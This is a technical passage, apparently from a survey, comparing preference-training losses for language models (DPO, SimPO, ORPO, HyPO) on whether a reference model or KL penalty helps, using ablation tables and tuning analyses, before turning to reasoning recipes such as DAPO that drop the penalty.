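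The argument for dropping the reference model is that the finished model does not use it to generate text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that SimPO's reward ranks two responses in the same order as the policy's length-normalised likelihood, while DPO's reward often does not. Meng and colleagues found that, on their training data, the DPO-trained policy gave the losing response the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly.

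*AlphaDPO* interprets SimPO as DPO with the constant γ added and a uniform reference model, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. After division by length, this reference contributes the same amount to both responses and cancels out. SimPO can then be described as replacing an informative reference with an uninformative one, rather than removing the reference. The two descriptions differ mostly in wording, since a uniform model never has to run and doesn't keep the policy near anything useful.

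### What the SimPO ablations isolate

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models in two settings each. In the Base setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback's ready-made pairs. In the Instruct setting, they took a publicly released chat model, sampled five responses from it to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst, so the pairs came from the reference model itself.

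The main measure in the SimPO experiments was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against its own answers. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for the judge's preference for long answers. On this measure, SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, SimPO led by 1.2 to 7.5 points.

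Those leads reflect three changes made together. The ablations, which used only the Mistral models, separate the effects of some of them. All figures are length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Loss | Reference | Length normalisation | Fixed margin γ | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | yes | yes | no | 21.0 | 21.7 |
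| DPO with γ | yes | no | yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | no | yes | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | no | no | yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Three on/off choices give eight possible losses, but the table includes only six. The two missing losses are DPO with only the reference removed and SimPO with only a reference added. The table therefore doesn't show how changing the reference alone affects either method, which is the comparison readers most want.

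Comparing length-normalised DPO with SimPO at γ = 0 comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference model. Both methods divide by length and have no fixed margin, but only DPO uses a reference. The Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct experiments share a base architecture, benchmark and prompts, yet removing the reference lowers the win rate by 4.2 points in Mistral-Base (21.0 to 16.8) and raises it by 9.2 points in Mistral-Instruct (21.7 to 30.9).

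Meng and colleagues do not explain this reversal. It may arise because the reference model wrote both responses in each Mistral-Instruct pair, so its relative probabilities may be a poor guide to which is better, and γ_ref may add mostly noise. But a poorly tuned run could produce much of the same pattern. Length-normalised DPO scored 5.1 points below ordinary DPO in that setting. It probably needs a β on SimPO's scale, and the paper lists no search range for it. If a better-tuned version had matched ordinary DPO at 26.8, the gain from removing the reference would be 4.1 points instead of 9.2.

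The table contains another comparison of this kind, between DPO with γ and SimPO without length normalisation. Here, removing the reference lowers the score in both settings, by 3.3 points in Mistral-Base and 3.9 in Mistral-Instruct.

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that is missing from SimPO's table. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO, then again with the reference model removed and not replaced, choosing the best β for each. Removing the reference lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.25 to 12.84 and made responses about twice as long. This agrees with *ξ-DPO* (2026), which describes simple removal as unbalancing the chosen and rejected responses and SimPO's normalisation as the remedy.

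Without length normalisation, removing the reference model lowered scores by 3 to 4 points in all three comparisons. With length normalisation, the effect depended on the setting. The most likely reason is that the reference model and length normalisation both reduce length bias. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability under each trained Mistral-Base policy. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, so length normalisation reduced the bias more than the reference model did.

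The effects of the other two components fit this account. Adding length normalisation raised the win rate by 9.6 and 13.0 points when there was no reference, but with a reference it gave +5.9 and −5.1. A fixed margin was worth 4.7 and 1.2 points without a reference. With one, it gave +0.1 and −3.8, presumably because DPO already has a margin for each pair. (These figures also differ in whether the third component was present, so they are only a rough guide to how the components interact.)

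Liu and colleagues' run also weakens the argument about mismatched rankings. Their reference-free policy gave the winning response a higher probability than the losing one in 69.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.5% for DPO. Its own answers were still worse than DPO's, so ranking two existing responses correctly does not guarantee that a policy will generate good ones.

SimPO's success is also unusual among reference-free losses. Meng and colleagues tested four others: RRHF, SLiC-HF, ORPO and CPO, which combines an unnormalised, reference-free version of DPO's loss with a supervised term. All four had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in every setting. In the Llama-3-Instruct setting, SimPO scored 44.7, the other four reference-free methods scored at most 31.3, and the four methods with a reference scored at least 33.1. These results suggest that removing the reference does not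 by itself explain SimPO's gain.

### How much tuning and noise could explain

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately but searched more settings for SimPO than for DPO. They tried two values of β and six of γ for SimPO, up to 12 combinations, and three values of β for DPO. They searched the same four learning rates for every method and reported the best result.

A larger hyperparameter search produces a higher maximum even when no setting is truly better. The standard deviation of the AlpacaEval 2 win rates was between 1.0 and 1.4 points for DPO and SimPO. If all settings of a method were equally good and scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of 12 would beat the best of 3 by about 0.9 points on average. That is too little to explain SimPO's lead over DPO in these setups, but it is a large share of some smaller differences, such as the 1.2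 points that γ added in Mistral-Instruct.

Those standard deviations are about what a test with 805 questions would produce by chance. They probably leave out the variation between training runs with different random seeds. The 4.2-point loss in Mistral-Base is therefore likely to be a real difference between those two models, but less certainly a difference between the two losses. (Later comparisons gave the competing losses equal tuning.)

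The gap between the methods also depends on the data. In a July 2024 revision, Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the winning and losing responses for Llama-3-Instruct. DPO and SimPO then had identical raw win rates of 47.5%, but SimPO still led 53.7% to 48.2% on the length-controlled measure because its answers were shorter. On Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, SimPO led 72.4% to 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 59.1% to 58.9% on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and better preference data shrink the differences between algorithms.

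### Drift without a penalty

Meng and colleagues measured SimPO's low KL divergence in the Mistral-Base setting. Raising β reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, and more sharply for DPO. A smaller β gave a better win rate despite the larger divergence. They attribute this to the weakness of the starting model, which left little reason to stay close to it. In some other settings, including Llama-3-Instruct, a large β did better.

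They measured this divergence on the winning responses of held-out pairs, not on text the trained policy generated. A policy can stay close to the reference on responses that resemble its training data and still behave very differently when it generates its own text. The measurement could easily miss a policy that had started repeating itself, because the dataset's winning responses would never put it in a context where it does so.

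In one ablation, SimPO without length normalisation produced long and repetitive text. Its AlpacaEval answers in the Mistral-Base setting averaged 2,345 characters, compared with 1,868 for full SimPO and 1,477 for DPO. DPO does not divide by length either, so its reference model seems to have been enough to prevent the problem in that setting.

Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with proper tuning, but they warn that without explicit regularisation SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, with a low loss and degenerate output. The loss depends only on the difference between two average log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. Suppose the average log-probability of the preferred response falls from −1.0 to −2.0 nats per token, and that of the rejected response from −1.2 to −4.0. The gap widens from 0.2 to 2.0 nats, so the loss falls. But the probability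 that the preferred response lost has gone to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not measure their quality.

As γ increased, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the average log-likelihood of the winning responses fell. The win rate rose at first and then fell. DPO's reference model protects against this loss of likelihood less than its origin in a KL penalty suggests, because γ_ref is a constant and the DPO loss can also fall while both responses lose probability. An online version of SimPO's objective, in which the policy trains on its own samples, is a harder test of this risk and belongs with the experiments that use a held-back measure of quality.

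### A supervised loss as a substitute anchor

A supervised term, −λ ln π_θ(y_w|x), guards against this failure because it rises whenever the winner becomes less probable, whatever happens to the loser.

The supervised term on the winning responses acts somewhat like a reference model. Averaged over responses sampled from some model, −ln π_θ(y|x) equals the KL divergence from that model to the policy, plus a constant. In the Instruct settings, the winners are the best of five samples from the starting model, so the supervised term pulls the policy towards an improved version of the starting model, with the forward KL divergence as the measure of distance. In the Base settings, it pulls the policy towards whatever models or people wrote the dataset's winners.

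When Meng and colleagues added this term to SimPO in the Llama-3-Instruct setting with the better preference labels, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering most of the drop from the model's 68.7% before preference training. The average over six standard benchmarks, including GSM8K, hardly changed (67.7 to 68.0).

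The anchor thus preserved an old skill but lowered the win rate. Because the paper does not report λ, it is unclear how much win rate has to be given up to keep that skill. As printed, the added term is not divided by length, unlike the preference term, so even a moderate λ could have made it dominate the training. A weaker anchor might have kept more of the win rate.

The table compares the two kinds of anchor using GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, from the main experiments. DPO has a reference model, ORPO has a supervised term, and SimPO has neither.

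| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 66.7 |

DPO's score stayed close to the score before training only in Mistral-Instruct, which suggests that its reference model did not protect existing abilities well. In both Llama-3-Instruct rows, DPO lost 14 to 19 points, slightly more than SimPO did. SimPO did clearly worse than DPO in two of the five rows, by 5 and 7 points, so the reference may offer a little protection, but not reliably. ORPO kept or improved the score in two rows and lost only 2 to 4 points in the other three.

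Meng and colleagues suggest that the supervised term explains ORPO's results, which is plausible. RRHF is a partial counterexample, because it also has a supervised term but its GSM8K score in the Mistral-Base setting dropped to 4.8%. The learning rate also affects how much a SimPO model's mathematical performance declines, so a supervised term is not the only way to limit the decline.

### ORPO puts the anchor first

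The supervised term is the main part of ORPO's loss. When Hong and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset, the log-probability of the rejected responses rose too. The model was learning the general style of the data, which both kinds of response share. They therefore added a term that penalises the rejected response.

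Let P(y|x) be the geometric average of the response's token probabilities, so that ln P(y|x) = (1/|y|) ln π_θ(y|x), and let odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x)). Then

L_ORPO = E{ −ln P(y_w|x) − λ ln σ( ln( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) ) }

With λ = 0.1, the value used for ORPO's Mistral models, ORPO is supervised fine-tuning with a mild correction. For example, if the winner has an average token probability of 0.5 and the loser 0.4, their odds are 1 and 0.667, a ratio of 1.5. The supervised part of the loss is then 0.693, and the odds-ratio part is 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.051. The gradient pushes ln P of the winner up with a strength of 1.08, of which 1 comes from the supervised term, and pushes ln P of the loser down with a strength of 0.07.

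Hong and colleagues trained Mistral with different values of λ, where a higher λ gives the supervised term less relative weight. At λ = 0.1, the rejected responses did not become less probable. At λ = 1, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable while the gap between them widened, which a purely relative loss also permits. The model trained with λ = 1 did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and better on role-play, humanities and general science questions. A supervised term therefore prevents drift only if its relative weight is large enough.

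### Why ORPO's results cannot isolate the reference

ORPO starts from a pretrained model, while DPO and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF) start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues compared the three methods on small OPT models and scored the responses with a separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won on two preference datasets.

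| Model size | Against DPO, HH-RLHF | Against DPO, UltraFeedback | Against PPO, HH-RLHF | Against PPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7 | 48.8 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| 350 million | 49.4 | 50.5 | 79.4 | 85.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 65.7 |

ORPO beat PPO in every comparison. It lost to or drew with DPO at the two smaller model sizes and beat it at the largest. The PPO runs included a KL penalty with an initial coefficient of 0.1. They optimised scores from a 350-million-parameter reward model, but a different, larger model judged their outputs. Hong and colleagues blame PPO's poor results on that mismatch and on PPO's instability, neither of which is an effect of the penalty.

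ORPO's leads looked bigger on larger models. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 6.35% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after ORPO and 0.78% after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, won 9.44% after ORPO, while its output after supervised fine-tuning and DPO was too poor to evaluate. But supervised fine-tuning alone, before the reference model had any role, had already left Phi-2 with only 0.11% wins and Llama 2 with unusable output. DPO then used these weak models as both its starting point and its reference.

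The best-known comparison was with Zephyr, a Mistral model that another team had trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. An ORPO model trained on the same preference data won 11.33% of its comparisons, and Zephyr won 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the two are indistinguishable. Zephyr was also trained on additional example conversations, so the ORPO result is a good argument for a shorter pipeline but not evidence about the reference term.

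Replacing the whole pipeline changes too many things at once:

- ORPO learns from the preferred responses and the comparisons together, while DPO's pipeline learns from them in sequence.
- ORPO divides by length and compares odds, while DPO compares unnormalised probability ratios.
- In the controlled experiments, ORPO trained for up to 10 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. DPO had one supervised epoch at 10⁻⁵ and then up to three at 5 × 10⁻⁶.
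- DPO's β stayed at 0.1 in every experiment, with no search.

The ORPO paper doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model, which would require adding one to ORPO's odds-ratio term, or starting ORPO and DPO from the same checkpoint and equalising the rest. The paper's results on variety don't isolate it either. Phi-2 trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to repeated samples of the same prompt than Phi-2 trained with DPO (average similarity 0.89 against 0.80). One would expect this from a policy without a KL penalty, but a supervised term that concentrates probability on one good answer would also produce it.

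Meng and colleagues removed one of these differences by starting ORPO from the same supervised checkpoints as the other methods, and found that this improved ORPO's results. In their comparison, DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than ORPO in all four settings (15.1 to 14.7, 26.8 to 24.5, 18.2 to 12.2 and 40.3 to 28.5). Liu and colleagues found that DPO scored 16.25 with β = 0.01, above ORPO's published 14.7, but scored below ORPO with the usual β of 0.1. These results reverse ORPO's original advantage, but Meng and colleagues searched learning rates only up to 10⁻⁶, an eighth of the rate used in ORPO's own paper. ORPO may therefore have been undertrained in their comparison, and DPO may have been mistuned in the original one.

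## Independent comparisons of preference losses

Tuning ORPO and DPO equally would show whether poor settings explain their conflicting results. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) attempted this for eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, using about 651 GPU-days.

### ORPO with a separate supervised stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues first separated ORPO's supervised term from its odds-ratio term. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, then trained it on the preference pairs with the odds-ratio term alone. For comparison, they also used the original combined loss to train both the pretrained model and the fine-tuned model. They trained the pretrained model for up to two epochs to keep the training budgets similar. The scores are win rates in per cent.

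| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Original ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuned | Original ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned | Odds-ratio term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Separating supervised fine-tuning from preference training brought ORPO roughly level with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. This is better evidence about the reference model than ORPO's original results, because the odds-ratio term alone has neither a reference model nor a supervised term. The odds-ratio loss also doesn't prevent the preferred response from becoming less probable. The paper argues that the supervised term was redundant because the odds-ratio term, when expanded, already contains −ln P(y_w|x), but the rest of the expression can cancel that part. For example, if the preferred response's average token probability falls from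 0.5 to 0.3 and the rejected response's from 0.4 to 0.1, the odds-ratio loss still drops from 0.511 to 0.231.

The original loss did best at the highest λ and learning rate in its grid, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. Win rates are also a poor measure of skills the model already had, such as school mathematics, which ORPO's supervised term seemed to preserve in experiments by Meng and colleagues.

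Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied ORPO's log-odds by a coefficient β, which the original method fixes at 1. Like β in SimPO, it sets how large a lead the preferred response needs before a pair stops affecting training, and it does not penalise KL divergence. Tuning it added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the 8B model and 7.0 points on a summarisation task for a 3B model. Some of ORPO's earlier deficit may therefore have come from having one fewer setting to tune.

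### Eight losses under one search

In the main comparison, every Llama and Mistral model went through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, and then preference training on UltraFeedback. The losses DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero use a reference model, while SimPO, ORPO and its relative ASFT do not.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. IPO replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error around a target gap. The other four losses are pointwise, meaning they push the winner's score up and the loser's score down separately.

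The Llama experiments used at least six values of β for each loss and, for most losses, three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. A second set of experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of worked mathematical solutions and checked the models' final answers on six benchmarks, without relying on a language model as judge. For each group of losses, the table averages the best score of each loss, using length-controlled win rate (%) for Llama and accuracy (%) for Qwen.

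| Model | Pairwise, reference | Pairwise, no reference | Pointwise, reference | Pointwise, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.3 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 | 28.0 | 23.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 30.1 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, maths | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 30.8 |

Among the pairwise losses, those with and without a reference differ by less than a point on average in every row. Whether a loss is pairwise matters more, at least on Llama 3.1 8B, where the four pairwise losses beat the four pointwise ones by 5.1 points on average and each scored at least as high as every pointwise loss. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B, where IPO, which uses a reference, had the best length-controlled win rate and SimPO, which does not, had the best Arena-Hard score.

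Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to pointwise training using some of the model's capacity to adjust the general level of scores for each prompt. Pairwise training doesn't need to do this, because its loss stays the same when every score for a prompt rises or falls by the same amount. In a toy experiment with very small neural networks, the gap appeared only when the data contained prompt-level biases, and it disappeared once the networks were large enough. This would explain why the differences are small on tasks that are very easy or very hard for a given model.

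All three reference-free losses divide by response length and none of the five reference-based losses do, so these results still do not isolate the effect of the reference model. They compare using a reference model with normalising by length, and the two perform about equally well. This fits the earlier explanation that both reduce length bias.

How a loss uses the reference model can matter more than whether it uses one. A forward-KL version of DPO scored lower than standard DPO on mathematics, by 3.4 points at 7B and 4.4 points at 14B, but it also had a smaller search over learning rates.

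The reference did seem to make training less sensitive to hyperparameters. Across the Llama runs, performance with reference-based losses was less likely to deteriorate as the ratio of learning rate to β changed, though their best scores were no higher. ORPO had the highest single score on the 8B model, 28.3, but its best three settings averaged 25.7, the lowest of the pairwise losses. DPO and IPO also did better when the supervised stage had used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat. That experiment reused the settings chosen for the full dataset, so it also tests how well the losses tolerate imperfect settings.

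### How weak DPO's constraint can be

DPO's best β on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, far below the usual 0.1. Liu and colleagues had already found in 2024 that 0.1 was too high. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on UltraFeedback, varying only β. The table shows their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
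| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Weakening the constraint improved scores up to a point, after which they dropped sharply. For both models, halving β from its best value lowered the score by 2.6 to 3.9 points, which put Tulu 2 below its starting score. The drop did not show up in ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a policy orders correctly. When β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the Mistral policy's ranking accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.4%, while its win rate fell.

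Changes in the probabilities of individual tokens probably explain some of the damage. The token that ends a response lost more probability than any other common token, and lost more at smaller β, so the answers grew longer. A constraint on the probability of whole responses does not prevent extreme changes to single tokens, such as a log-probability difference of −10, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

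The best β in the later study, 0.003, is below the point at which both of these models deteriorated. However, Liu and colleagues trained for up to three epochs with batches of 32 pairs, while Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch with batches of 128, so the earlier study made up to twelve times as many updates. Longer runs may need a larger β.

The run with no reference worked best at β = 100. At that value, a pair almost stops contributing once the preferred response leads by 0.05 nats, so training concentrates on pairs that are still in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues also tried a reference that ignores the prompt, using the starting model's probability for the response on its own. This probability reflects how long and how fluent a text is but not whether it answers the question. The resulting model had a win rate of 13.63%, compared with 12.84% with no reference and 16.25%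 with the ordinary one. Its average response length was 389, compared with 745 with no reference and 359 with the ordinary one. Ignoring the prompt therefore kept nearly all the control over length but less than a quarter of the gain in win rate, which suggests that the ordinary reference does more than correct for length. However, Liu and colleagues reported only one run of each kind.

The same study replaced the usual reference model with stronger models. On their own, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 20.55 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.40. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

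| Reference model | Score when training Mistral 7B | Score when training Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own starting point | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral Instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model improved only with the reference model from its own family (Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned Llama 2). With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 produced degenerate output at every β of 0.1 or below. Llama 3 tokenizes text differently from Tulu 2, but this did no harm because DPO needs only the total probability of each response.

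With a suitable stronger reference, the best β rose to 1.0, 50 to 100 times the best value with the original reference. The policy appears to be learning from a better model, since it starts some distance from the new reference and a large β trains it to reproduce that model's probability gaps between responses. Mistral 7B ended just below its new reference's score. The gain from the stronger reference is a reason to choose a good one, but it does not show that a policy benefits from staying near its own starting point.

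### Length-normalised DPO against SimPO

Comparing SimPO with length-normalised DPO is a closer test of the reference model's effect, because both losses normalise for length. They differ only in the margin, which is constant in SimPO but computed from the reference model for each pair in length-normalised DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, includes this comparison on UltraFeedback, starting from an early supervised checkpoint that averaged 55.7 across a set of benchmarks.

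| Loss | Settings tried | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 1 or 3 | 32 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The project adopted length-normalised DPO because it was the only loss that beat the starting checkpoint, but it did so in only two of six settings. The six settings averaged 54.1, which is below the single score for ordinary DPO. Run length also mattered about as much as the choice of loss. With the learning rate and β unchanged, length-normalised DPO scored 57.3 after one epoch and 53.4 after three. SimPO had only a quarter as many updates as the one-epoch run. The comparison is a good reason not to trust published SimPO settings on a new model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing the reference model.

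The *Tulu 3* team also confirmed that computing the reference probabilities in advance saves memory and leaves the training losses nearly identical.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a more thorough search in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, using about 86,000 GPU-hours on one model, Phi-3 Medium. They trained it on comparisons of safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another dataset, and used a separate reward model as the judge. They searched the same grid of epochs and learning rates for all three losses, combined with five values of β for DPO, six for length-normalised DPO, and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO.

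At their best settings, the losses performed similarly. SimPO beat length-normalised DPO by win rates of 51.1% to 46.4%, and ordinary DPO by 51.1% to 47.5%. With each loss at its 75th-percentile setting, ordinary DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Ordinary DPO was therefore the most sensitive to its settings in this comparison, which appears to conflict with Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found that reference-based losses were more stable. But length-normalised DPO also uses a reference model and was robust, so length normalisation is a more likely source of SimPO's robustness than the lack of a reference model.

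Ahrabian and colleagues measured 21% less KL divergence from the starting model for SimPO than for DPO, and 26% less for length-normalised DPO. But SimPO's responses were also 23% shorter, and a divergence summed over tokens tends to be smaller for shorter responses. Dividing the reported divergence by the average length gives about 0.46 nats per token for DPO, 0.47 for SimPO and 0.40 for length-normalised DPO. By this rough measure, SimPO moved the model about as far from its starting point as DPO did, and only length-normalised DPO, which combines a reference model with length normalisation, reduced the drift.

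The two studies found opposite results when comparing SimPO with length-normalised DPO. In each, the winning loss was tried with more settings than the other, six versus two in *Tulu 3* and 24 versus six in the Phi-3 experiments.

### Dropping the reference for some pairs

The reference can be kept for some preference pairs and removed for others. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, focus on what they call pessimistic pairs, in which the reference model gives the losing response the higher probability. On these pairs, DPO can reward a policy that still prefers the losing response, so its gradient fades too early. Suppose β = 1, the reference gives the winning response a log-probability 3 nats below the losing one's, and the policy has narrowed this gap to 1 nat. DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.12, while a loss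 with no reference would give it 0.73.

A better reference model only partly solves the problem. Even a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback gave negative reference margins on about 45% of the pairs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which sets every negative reference margin to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

In their cleanest test, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with HyPO, using the same supervised checkpoint, the same learning rate and β = 0.01. The HyPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO, and ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9%. Adding a supervised term to DPO raised its win rate to only 26.1%, even with the best of five weights.

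The explanation is weaker at the β they used, 0.01. The two weights in the example then become 0.495 and 0.502, so the correction matters mainly for pairs with reference margins of tens of nats or more. In many of these pairs, the winner is probably much longer than the loser. HyPO's raw win rate rose by 6.6 points, more than its length-controlled win rate, which is consistent with its answers having grown longer. HyPO also gives each pair at least as much weight as DPO does at any given point in training, so some of the improvement could come from stronger updates, which a higher learning rate might also have given DPO.

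The paper's main results come from a fuller recipe that scored 34.7% in the same setting. It gained 10.4 points over DPO: 4.5 from correcting the pessimistic pairs, 4.4 from using a SimPO-trained model as the reference, and 1.5 from adding a fixed margin. SimPO, which uses no reference model, scored 30.7%, above the 28.8% from the correction alone, so HyPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO depended on using a SimPO-trained reference.

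The evidence for keeping the reference on only some pairs is suggestive but incomplete. Dropping it on pessimistic pairs raised Llama's score by 4.5 points, and dropping it on all pairs lowered Mistral's by 3.4 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. These results suggest that the reference helps on pairs it already orders correctly, where its margin makes the policy keep widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. No experiment uses one model, with everything else fixed, to compare keeping the reference on all pairs, dropping it on pessimistic pairs, and dropping it on all pairs.

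Partial removal also has drawbacks. If a preference label is wrong and the reference model correctly assigns the better response a higher probability, HyPO trains harder on the error than DPO does. On GSM8K, the full recipe scored 1 to 5 points below DPO in three of four settings and 0.3 points above it in the other.

### What equal tuning changes in the original claims

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Results from later comparisons vary widely. The last column gives the difference in length-controlled win rate, except for Tulu 3, where it is the difference between the best average benchmark scores.

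| Comparison | DPO settings | SimPO settings | SimPO's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 18 | 28 | −0.9 |
| *Tulu 3* | 1 | 2 | −2.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues, four settings | 4 | 4 | 3.3 to 6.4 |

The last row is only partly a replication with equal tuning, because Yuan and colleagues reused some of the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released. Yuan and colleagues also tried only β = 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, while the wider search found best values of 0.003 to 0.01 in its UltraFeedback experiments. A method can be undertuned even when every method gets the same number of settings, if its best setting lies outside the grid. This may have happened to SimPO on mathematics, since its best β was the largest value tested at both Qwen sizes. It trailed DPO by 1.3 points at each size.

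SimPO's large advantage over DPO therefore seems to depend on how well DPO is tuned. SimPO's more modest claim, that a preference loss can match DPO without a reference model, holds up well on AlpacaEval 2 for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The comparisons did not support the claim that ORPO saves a training stage. Single-stage ORPO performed clearly worse than supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and the odds-ratio term caught up only with a separate supervised stage. ORPO can also fail badly in some setups. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), it cut the average score of a Llama 3.2 3B model from 6.33 to 2.12, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO to within a point of DPO on a model of the same family and size.

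## Published reasoning recipes that drop or keep the penalty

Many teams that train reasoning models with reinforcement learning now set the KL coefficient β to zero. Their published recipes show that a strong reasoning model can be trained without the penalty, but they provide much less evidence about whether the penalty would have made the same model better or worse.

### DAPO's argument

Later recipes copied from DAPO, whose team wanted to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained that model with reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first, an approach that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes as a new paradigm. In such training, answers tend to get longer as they get better. The DAPO team's first GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reached with the same base model.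 The finished recipe reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

*DAPO* argues against the KL penalty in four sentences. The argument is that RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can end up far from there, so the restriction "is not necessary".

The fact that a policy can drift far from the base model does not by itself justify dropping the penalty, since drift is also the usual reason for having one. The argument holds only if the drift is part of what makes the model better, so that a penalty would limit the improvement. This is plausible, because the team saw almost no checking or backtracking early in training and clear examples of both later on, and a base model that solves almost no AIME problems is not worth staying close to for its own sake. But the paper's training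 curves show only answer length, reward, entropy and average token probability, not KL divergence from the base model, so they don't measure how far the policy drifted.

The argument is stronger for large values of β. The earlier calculation, in which 4.61 nats were enough to turn a 1% success rate into near certainty, assumed that training only picks out right answers the reference model already gives. A policy that changes how it writes throughout an answer is penalized on every token. If the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, it totals 100 nats over a 10,000-token answer. At β = 0.04 the penalty is then 4, twice the gap between DAPO's rewards for a right answer (1) and a wrong one (−1), before GRPO rescales the advantages. At β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.1.

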